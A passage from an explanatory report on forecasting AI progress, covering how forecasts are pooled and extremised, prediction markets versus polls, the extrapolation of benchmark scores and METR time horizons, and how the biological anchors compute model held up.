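This explains why the best forecasters' pooled forecasts often need less extremising. Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that recruited thousands of volunteers for a geopolitical forecasting tournament. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the tournament from 2011 to 2015. After each season the project put its top 2% of forecasters into teams of superforecasters, who shared what they found. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the last season the project extremised the pooled forecasts of ordinary teams with a power of 1.5 and those of superforecaster teams with a power of 1.32, both estimated from earlier seasons. Members of superforecaster teams had already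 seen most of one another's evidence, so their average needed less correction.

### What the tests found

Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested aggregation rules on the project's data, using forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events that had resolved. They found that their one-parameter formula, which extremises the geometric mean of odds, beat several widely used rules.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar tested 44 superforecasters on 123 events, 23 of which happened. The mean of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.132, and the geometric mean of their odds scored 0.128. A formula that estimated from the forecasts how much evidence people shared, and extremised accordingly, scored 0.123. Someone who knew in advance that 19% of the events would happen, and forecast 19% for each, would have scored 0.152. The ranking fits the theory, but the best and worst rules differed by only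 0.009, on only 123 events.

Metaculus questions allow a larger test, with forecasters who were less selected. The table gives Brier scores for 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, first with each forecaster's latest forecast weighted equally and then with recent forecasts weighted more.

| Rule | Equal weights | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
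| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremised away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| The same, extremised away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Choosing between the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds makes a small difference. Favouring recent forecasts helped more than switching from the worst of these rules to the best, presumably because some older forecasts were out of date.

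Choosing how far to extremise is harder. In an earlier test on 847 Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more, a power of 2.5 left the Brier score almost unchanged but worsened the log score from −0.370 to −0.386, because a high power makes any miss more confident. On AI questions, Metaculus found that its weighted and extremised forecast beat the plain median on yes-or-no questions but did slightly worse on numerical ones, where the community had already been overconfident on some of its worst misses.

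The last row of the table uses 36% because that was the share of these questions that resolved yes. Nobody knew that figure beforehand, so the result slightly overstates how well the method would have done. The idea behind it is still sound. If forecasters start from a common estimate and each then learns something different, the pooled forecast should move further from that estimate, which need not be 50%.

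Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, worked out the theory of extremising for forecasts of quantities. In their example, a country's economy has historically grown by 3% a year, and three models forecast growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1% for next year. The mean forecast is 1.3%. Extremising moves it further from 3%, and multiplying its distance from 3% by 1.5 would give 0.5%.

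Neyman and Roughgarden judged each rule by its worst case over the ways information could be divided among experts, assuming each extra expert's information is worth less than the last. They measured each rule's improvement on the starting estimate as a share of the improvement available to someone who knew everything the experts knew. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 34%, and averaging then extremising guarantees 41%. The best extremising factor rises towards √3, about 1.73, as the group grows. No single factor suits every group, because experts who all know the same thing need no extremising and experts with entirely separate evidence need a great deal. Applying the result to probabilities, as the Metaculus test did, goes beyond what they proved.

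For the five disaster forecasts above, the result of extremising depends heavily on the starting point. Their geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 4.4%. Extremising away from 50% with a power of 1.5 lowers this to 1.0%. But if the forecasters all started at 1% and then moved higher on average because of their separate evidence, extremising away from 1% with the same power raises the pooled forecast to 8.9%.

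*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses ratios from Tetlock's tournament to suggest that a reader who puts the chance at about 20%, and takes other people's views as seriously as their own, might have to drop to 10% or 7% because of extremising alone. That is right only if the reader started above 20%, since extremising would raise the estimate of someone who started at 5% and moved up after seeing the evidence. The tournament ratios also come from questions that mostly resolved within months. A 2022 study by Satopää and colleagues suggests that forecasters are often about equally ignorant on distant questions, so there is little separate evidence to combine. They recommend giving people a relevant base rate (how often such things have happened before) and then averaging their answers. That is good advice for coups and elections, but no one has a base rate for AI that transforms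 the economy.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Researchers have repeatedly found that a plain average of forecasts does about as well as one with carefully fitted weights, even though giving good forecasters more weight seems an obvious improvement. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. The standard explanation, given in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), is that complex models need a lot of training data and human experts rarely supply enough.

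Weights fitted to past results can do worse than equal weights, even when one forecaster is better than the other. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors centred on the truth, with a variance of 1 for the better forecaster and 1.5 for the other. The ideal mix gives the better one 60% of the weight, and its errors have a variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only 4% worse. Weights estimated from past results beat equal weights only if they give the better forecaster between 50% and 70%. With normally distributed errors and 20 resolved questions for each forecaster, the estimate falls outside that range about a third of the time, and on average the fitted weights do slightly worse than equal ones.

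Dawes's rule of thumb for formulas reflects the same problem. With more forecasters, there are more weights to estimate and less data for each.

By its last season, the Good Judgment Project could draw on 346 resolved questions from the first three, more data than most projects have. In ordinary teams, it gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times as much weight as the median one. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found that the full procedure, which combined these weights with extremising and a preference for recent forecasts, did slightly better than a plain average on 136 questions.

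Choosing the right people made a bigger difference. Crowds of superforecasters scored about 21% better than ordinary crowds more than three times their size. A plain average of the superforecasters' forecasts beat the full procedure applied to the ordinary crowd by 15%. Selecting a small group is a crude form of weighting in which members get a weight of one and everyone else gets zero. It needs much less precision than fitting a separate weight for each person, although the project still had to follow thousands of people over hundreds of questions to find its superforecasters.

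The 2022 study splits forecasting error into bias, noise and missing information. For untrained forecasters a month before a question resolved, plain averaging lowered the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but raised it by about 0.02 by adding bias and losing information. For superforecasters, the differences between rules were small and not statistically significant. Except close to the resolution date, averaging their forecasts did as well as methods trained on past results, probably because most of their remaining disagreement was noise.

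There is much less data for weighting AI forecasters by their record on AI. The 64 resolved yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus analysis might be enough to identify a few very bad forecasters, but they are too few to set a weight for each forecaster. The alternative is to use records from other subjects, as panels of superforecasters do, which assumes that skill at forecasting elections, for example, carries over to AI.

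### Polls and prediction markets

A prediction market pools forecasts through trading. People buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%, and a trader who thinks that is too low can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Traders with better information or more confidence can give their forecasts more weight by betting more. In a prediction poll, people state their probabilities and get a score, and the organiser applies a rule to combine the probabilities.

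In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran the first large experiment comparing prediction markets with polls. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 Good Judgment Project forecasters to one or the other for two seasons, covering 261 events. The market's prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result, polls in which people worked in teams beat the market.

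The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. A likely reason is that a trader who corrects a price early has to tie up money until the question resolves, while a poll respondent does not. This matters for AI, where many of the important questions stay open for years, whereas the median question in the whole tournament was open for 82 days.

Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* notes that the experiment left out the superforecasters. Its traders also used play money, and could trade only when another trader would take the opposite side. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues later examined a market with an automated trader that always quotes a price, which worked better than the older design, especially on questions that few people traded. They then compared the improved market with team polls in the tournament's fourth season, using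 a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Ordinary crowds scored 0.215 in the market and 0.203 in the polls, and superforecasters scored 0.173 and 0.156. The polls did better with both groups, but only the difference between ordinary crowds and superforecasters was statistically significant. Most of the superforecasters had not been randomly assigned, so their two scores are a little less comparable.

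Markets and polls also seem to pick up different information. The 2022 study found that markets were the best of the simple methods at drawing out what individual forecasters knew, while statistical pooling was slightly better at reducing bias and noise. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining market prices with traders' own stated probabilities gave significantly better forecasts than the prices alone, which suggests that the prices had not captured everything the traders believed.

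Using real money does not obviously change the result, though the evidence is thinner. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket, a large real-money market, on whether four central banks would raise, hold or cut interest rates. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters' average score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159 (lower is better), and the superforecasters did better on 76% of days. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. The daily forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all the forecasts for one meeting are scored against the same decision.

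## How are trends in AI capability extrapolated, and how well has it worked?

Pools and markets need people to make the forecasts, but extrapolation models don't. People who extrapolate AI progress mostly extend the scores on a single benchmark, the length of task that AI systems can complete, or an index built from many benchmarks. (Models that start from computing power come in the next section.)

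### Benchmark scores on a logit scale

A benchmark score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a straight line drawn through past scores eventually reaches impossible values. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve. They stay near zero while almost every task is too hard, climb quickly through the middle, and rise more slowly once only the hardest tasks remain.

The logit turns that curve into a straight line. It is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and each doubling of the odds adds about 0.7, so going from 2% to 4%, from 10% to 18%, or from 90% to 95% counts as roughly the same amount of progress. Forecasters convert each score into a logit, fit a straight line to the logits over time, extend it to the forecast date, and convert the predicted logit, L, back into a score with 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

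Converting scores to logits before extrapolating matters most when scores are low. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a straight line through the raw scores gives 10% after another 18 months, while a straight line through the logits gives 26%.

One example is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which runs the test, reports a best score of 2.0% in late 2024, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3 model, and 40.7% at the end of 2025.

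These scores all come from version 1 of the test, but the testing conditions differed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI ran o3 itself, on 180 problems instead of 290 and possibly with more computing power. Epoch AI's own best score for o3 was about 18.7%. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the amount of text models could use on each problem tenfold, because they were increasingly reaching the limit. That change may explain some of the rise in scores during 2025.

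For each possible starting score, the table shows where a line from that score through the 40.7% reaches after one more year. The lines were fitted after the outcome was known, so they illustrate the method but don't count as a successful forecast.

| Score at the end of 2024 | Logit line, end of 2026 | Straight line, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 96% | 79% |
| 18.7% (o3, measured by Epoch AI) | 67% | 63% |
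| 24% (o3, measured by OpenAI) | 60% | 57% |

Changing the starting score moved the logit forecast by up to 36 points, while switching from a logit line to a straight one moved the forecast by at most 17 points. The starting scores of 2% and 24% are only about a month apart.

Todd reports that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. This must be a score on version 2 of the test, because Epoch AI replaced the test on 12 June, so the apparent match with the steepest line may partly reflect the change of test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the new version corrects 123 problems in the main set and removes five more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the new version but scored higher across the board.

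The correction may have had a large effect. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the hardest tier before the correction and 72.5% after it. That is a rise of about 1.6 on the logit scale, twice the rise from o3's 24% to 40.7% over the whole of 2025. If the correction also raised scores on the main set by 1.6, a score of 94% would correspond to about 77% on the old version. That is between the shallowest and steepest lines, which give about 55% and 90% for the end of September. The adjustment relies on one model and a different set of problems, but it casts doubt on the apparent success of the 96% forecast.

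### A doubling time for the time horizon

METR's time horizon has no upper limit, so it doesn't need a logit. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles every T months, where the slope determines T. Over t months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/T).

Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the forecast. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, and a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 64. A one-hour horizon would grow to about a day and a half of work in the first case and more than a week and a half in the second.

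The doubling time depends on which models the fit includes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and published doubling times for both versions.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth over two years, old tasks | Growth over two years, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13 times | 13 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 21 times | 48 times |
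| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 104 times | about 300 times |

(METR describes 196 days as seven months, though it is closer to six and a half, which is why the first row gives 13 and not 11.)

A trend fitted over a long window uses more models, so one unusual result matters less, but it averages today's pace of progress with the pace in 2019. A short window shows a change in pace sooner but leaves very few models to fit. Only some of the 11 record-setting models in METR's revised series came out after 2023.

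Changing the tasks had a similar effect to changing the window. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR says the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it attributes the change mainly to that and partly to random variation between runs. METR had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so although the line is fitted mechanically, the data partly reflect judgment.

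### One index from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because a test can't distinguish between models that all score near zero or near the maximum. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both come close to a perfect score on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which controls how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) would score about 23% and GPT-5 (capability 2.65) about 88%.

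Ho and colleagues then used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1, because otherwise many scales would fit the data equally well. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, so that the benchmarks would overlap enough to compare.

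Although the fit uses no dates, the capability of record-setting models rose roughly linearly over time, at 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). One year's progress is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The linear trend also gives some support to the logit method. Under the formula, the logit of a benchmark score equals α(C − D), so if capability rises steadily, so does the logit of every benchmark score.

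To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons. Scores on the scale explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The researchers' conversion formula implies that a gain of 0.55 units in a year would multiply the horizon by about 7.6, or one doubling every four months.

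A single number hides differences between models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the organisation's published index, which uses a rescaled version of the same method. Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects which model comes first, and that mix is somewhat arbitrary. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

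### Did progress speed up after 2024?

Ho and colleagues also fitted a line with one bend, which the fitting procedure placed in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. This fell just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for declaring a speed-up. The test also produces many false positives. On simulated data with no speed-up, it reported one 38% of the time on average.

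METR's data also suggest acceleration, since its doubling times are shorter in later time windows. This evidence is only partly independent because many of the same models appear in both data sets, but the two methods use very different tests, and METR's also relies on human working times.

One reason to doubt these extrapolations is that tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 models without assuming that they are. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

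Leading models passed through the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so that stretch could have produced a speed-up that had little to do with capability. If so, growth should have slowed afterwards, but it sped up. The best horizon grew from about 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every five or six months. Over the next 19 months it grew to about a working week, doubling every three and a half months.

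The human completion times are also uncertain, because METR often bases them on only a few successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis that allowed for this uncertainty, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves rose by 28–47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account. An error that affects every model equally shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The re-analysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the slope.

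Progress may have sped up again since late 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, using an internal version of Epoch AI's index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the measured increase on that index. The comparison period began in March 2024, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so the baseline already reflected the earlier speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

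The time horizons of public models don't yet show the pace doubling a second time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with METR's January estimate of 89 days (just under 3 months) for models since 2024. The two estimates come from different sets of tasks. Anthropic's internal models may have improved faster than the public ones.

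### Extrapolations published in advance

METR's first trend provides the clearest test. In March 2025, METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As Ho and colleagues note, it also saw signs of faster growth in 2024, with doubling closer to every four months. The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, and compares the projections with later measurements.

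| Model | Released | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 3.6 hours | 9.5 hours | at least 16 hours |
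| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | 6.6 hours | 27 hours | about a work week |

The first three measurements come from METR's January 2026 release. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Faisal gives the one for GPT-6 Astra. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 came out before METR fixed a modelling mistake, which METR (2026) says had raised recent models' horizons by up to about 20%. Even if they were 20% lower, at 2.9 and 4.3 hours, they would be well above the seven-month line and close to the four-month one.

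After 19 months, the seven-month trend's estimate was too low by a factor of six, if a work week means 40 hours. Measurement error can't account for the gap, because even the top of METR's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 106 minutes, would grow to less than 12 hours by September 2026 if it doubled every seven months. The four-month trend was much closer, but its estimate was also too low.

Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, METR's three doubling times from January give 16 hours for September 2026 using the longest window of data, 27 hours using data since 2023, and 57 hours using data since 2024. GPT-6 Astra's reported result was about 40 hours, so the longest window was the least accurate, though the shortest wasn't necessarily the best. The comparison is less exact because METR measured GPT-6 Astra with a new set of longer tasks.

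The combined index did better, though over a shorter period. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extrapolated it to a capability of 4.4 in October 2028, which they converted into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. (Their formula gives roughly 17 weeks only if a week has 168 hours, so in working weeks the horizon would be more than a year.) The same line passes through 3.3 in October 2026, which the formula converts into about 33 hours, close to the work week that METR reported. The fit covered years on both sides of April 2024, but it used record-setting models through late 2025, so it already included much of the faster progress.

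Ho and colleagues also tested their method using data up to September 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The fitted line slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They chose that date because it was about the worst possible one for the method, so the small error is encouraging. The error also shows how extrapolation fails, since a line fitted to past scores can't account for a new training method until the scores change.

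Another forecast failed much faster. Researchers measured how long a task models could complete without writing out any reasoning, and extrapolated the trend from 2019 to April 2026. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Models had made almost two years of expected progress, and perhaps four, in a few months. The estimate is rough because the model scored close to the maximum on the tasks, but even the bottom of its wider uncertainty range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast.

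Some forecasts have overestimated progress. In May 2025, a researcher at Epoch AI expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and considered a forecast of 75% reasonable. This was based partly on simulating progress on the benchmark with the little data available. The actual result was 40.7%. The researcher later attributed the error to relying too much on o3, which had raised the best score from 2% to about 25% within a month of the test's release, and to assuming that models would solve nearly all of the problems at one difficulty level before moving on to the next.

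Todd's trend-based forecasts predicted faster progress than most, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score passed 32% a year early and had almost reached 97% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models scored 53% by the end of 2025.

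Todd gives two main reasons. The first is the choice of window, as Todd's early forecasts fell between the fast and slow trends and gave too little weight to the chance of a further speed-up. The second is the scale. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that in a steady trend on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will expect a score that has just begun to rise to keep rising slowly.

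Forecasting a rate between the two trends was a defensible response to uncertainty in early 2025. A forecaster who thinks a four-month and a seven-month doubling time are equally likely should give a range that covers both, with only its middle falling between them. In one respect Todd did this, since the outcomes of three of the five formal forecasts fell within the stated ranges. The other two forecasts predicted much slower progress than occurred.

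### Saturation and contamination

Extrapolation needs a test that can still measure the models at the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, with the best models scoring so high that the test can no longer separate them. Forecasts more than two years ahead therefore often predict scores on a test that no one will be using by then.

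Saturation is a particular problem for logits, because the logit scale magnifies small differences near 100%. A gain from 94% to 97% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%. If 3% of the problems have wrong answer keys, no AI system can score above 97% by answering correctly, but a linear trend in logits still predicts scores approaching 100%. A more careful forecasting model would set a lower ceiling, but that requires knowing how many problems are faulty.

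Estimates of a benchmark's highest achievable score can be badly wrong. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. It later calculated that the models of the time could solve at most about 70% of the problems in version 1, even with many attempts. The 2026 audit then found errors in 42% of the problems. Anyone who extrapolated version 1 scores towards 96% was probably forecasting an unachievable score.

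A lower ceiling may also explain why some forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, were too high. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, some forecasters argued that scores were entering the steep part of the S-curve and would soon approach 90%. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. Together, the models Epoch AI had tested could solve 87% of the problems, so the limit for any single model may have been lower than forecasters assumed. Epoch AI considers chance another possible explanation.

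METR's time horizon measure saturates when it runs out of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, so the rest rely on estimates. The range for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under 3 hours to about 12. METR also found that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models approached the limit. A mistake it fixed in March had inflated the horizons of newer models much more than those of early models, which still failed plenty of tasks, so it had also made the trend look too steep.

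Adding harder tasks solves the problem but can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. METR's new tasks changed the slope, and FrontierMath's corrections raised every score. OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, keeps changing. Epoch AI reports that an update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks and that about 10% of them depend on live web pages, so scores from different months don't measure quite the same thing. Re-running old models on the new tasks would make the scores comparable again, but METR could do this for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

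Contamination is a separate problem, in which test questions or answers end up in a model's training data and the model can score well by remembering them. Sarma and colleagues found documented cases in widely used benchmarks. Newer models have had more chances to see an older test, so contamination can raise the latest scores the most and exaggerate the trend.

FrontierMath seemed at risk of contamination because OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI withholds part of the set from OpenAI, so results on the two groups can be compared. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 hardest-tier problems that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that it could not (50%). If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, the first share should have been higher. The samples are small and the two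 groups may differ in difficulty, but the result gives no sign of contamination. Most benchmarks have no hidden portion, so outsiders can't run the same check.

### From test scores to real work

An accurate benchmark forecast can still mislead people about what AI will do at work. METR compares the human completion times for its tasks to those of a new hire or freelancer with no knowledge of the project, not those of an experienced employee. Its tasks also have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

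In its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring the quality of philosophical arguments. METR also found that time horizons on checkable tasks were still growing exponentially.

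One explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of success. Software and mathematics provide one, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. If that is correct, a trend in coding tasks is a poor guide to progress on work without clear answers.

Real-world effects have also sometimes grown faster than their past trend. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI notes that many forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected revenue to double or triple each year, which gives at most $19.2 billion for the end of 2025. The actual figure, including the smaller xAI, was $30.4 billion. The respondents were close on most of the benchmark questions, and Epoch AI suspects they did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate.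 METR's judgment tasks currently have the same problem, because a single round of results can't show a trend.

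## Have models built on computing power dated human-level AI correctly?

Nobody knows which test score would mean that AI had matched people, so some forecasters use the human brain as a reference point instead of extending a trend in scores. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a system like a brain, then project the year when developers will be able to afford that much.

People have used computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a short history of these forecasts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both settled on the late 2020s. Of these dates, only 2010 has passed, and human-level AI had not arrived by then.

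### How biological anchors works

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed version, known as biological anchors, in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020). Cotra wanted to predict when a "transformative model" would arrive, an AI model that, once many copies were running, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the model's two parts. The first is the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 methods, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six estimates of the computation needed to produce it.

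The lifetime anchor counts what a brain computes from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. Three neural network anchors assume a network that runs at the brain's speed and has the usual number of parameters (adjustable values) for that speed. They differ in how much experience the system needs to show whether a change has helped, which is up to about 17 minutes for one, 12 days for another and 32 years for the third. The genome anchor assumes the same speed but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

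The second half is how fast affordable computation grows. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Together, these rates make effective compute (affordable computation adjusted for better algorithms) grow about 2.5-fold a year.

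Getting from 10²³ to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴ takes 300-billion-fold growth, or 29 years at 2.5 times a year, which gives 2049. The table shows this simplified calculation for each anchor, both at that growth rate and at the 10.7 times a year that researchers have since measured.

| Anchor | Weight | FLOP needed | Date at 2.5 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
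| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10³² | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2056 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2066 | 2037 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors were too low. The full model also used a spread of values around each anchor, limits on prices and spending, and a burst of spending before 2025. It gave an 8% chance of a transformative model before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

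### What happened to the inputs

Scott Alexander compared these assumptions with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's measurements.

Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She left out the length of training runs, and developers spent longer on each one. In all, the computation available for training grew 3.6 times a year. Her big error was on algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%, or threefold. Together, the growth in computation and the improvement in algorithms make the 10.7 in the table. Alexander puts the growth that Cotra expected at 3.6 times a year, more than her long-run rates imply, perhaps because of the early burst in spending.

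The estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 researchers needed 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that progress on a narrow, well-defined task would overstate progress towards a transformative model. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on the other three. Later research found that the measured pace varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy one.

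In the simplified calculation, keeping the study's own figure of 16 months would have moved the medium-horizon date from 2049 to 2043. Using the threefold rate for algorithms, and changing nothing else, moves it to 2035. Cotra's adjustment made the date about six years later, but the study's own rate was already far too slow.

Cotra revised the forecast well before these measurements were available. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress. In predictions for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and 5% that it would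 outperform the top human expert in every field.

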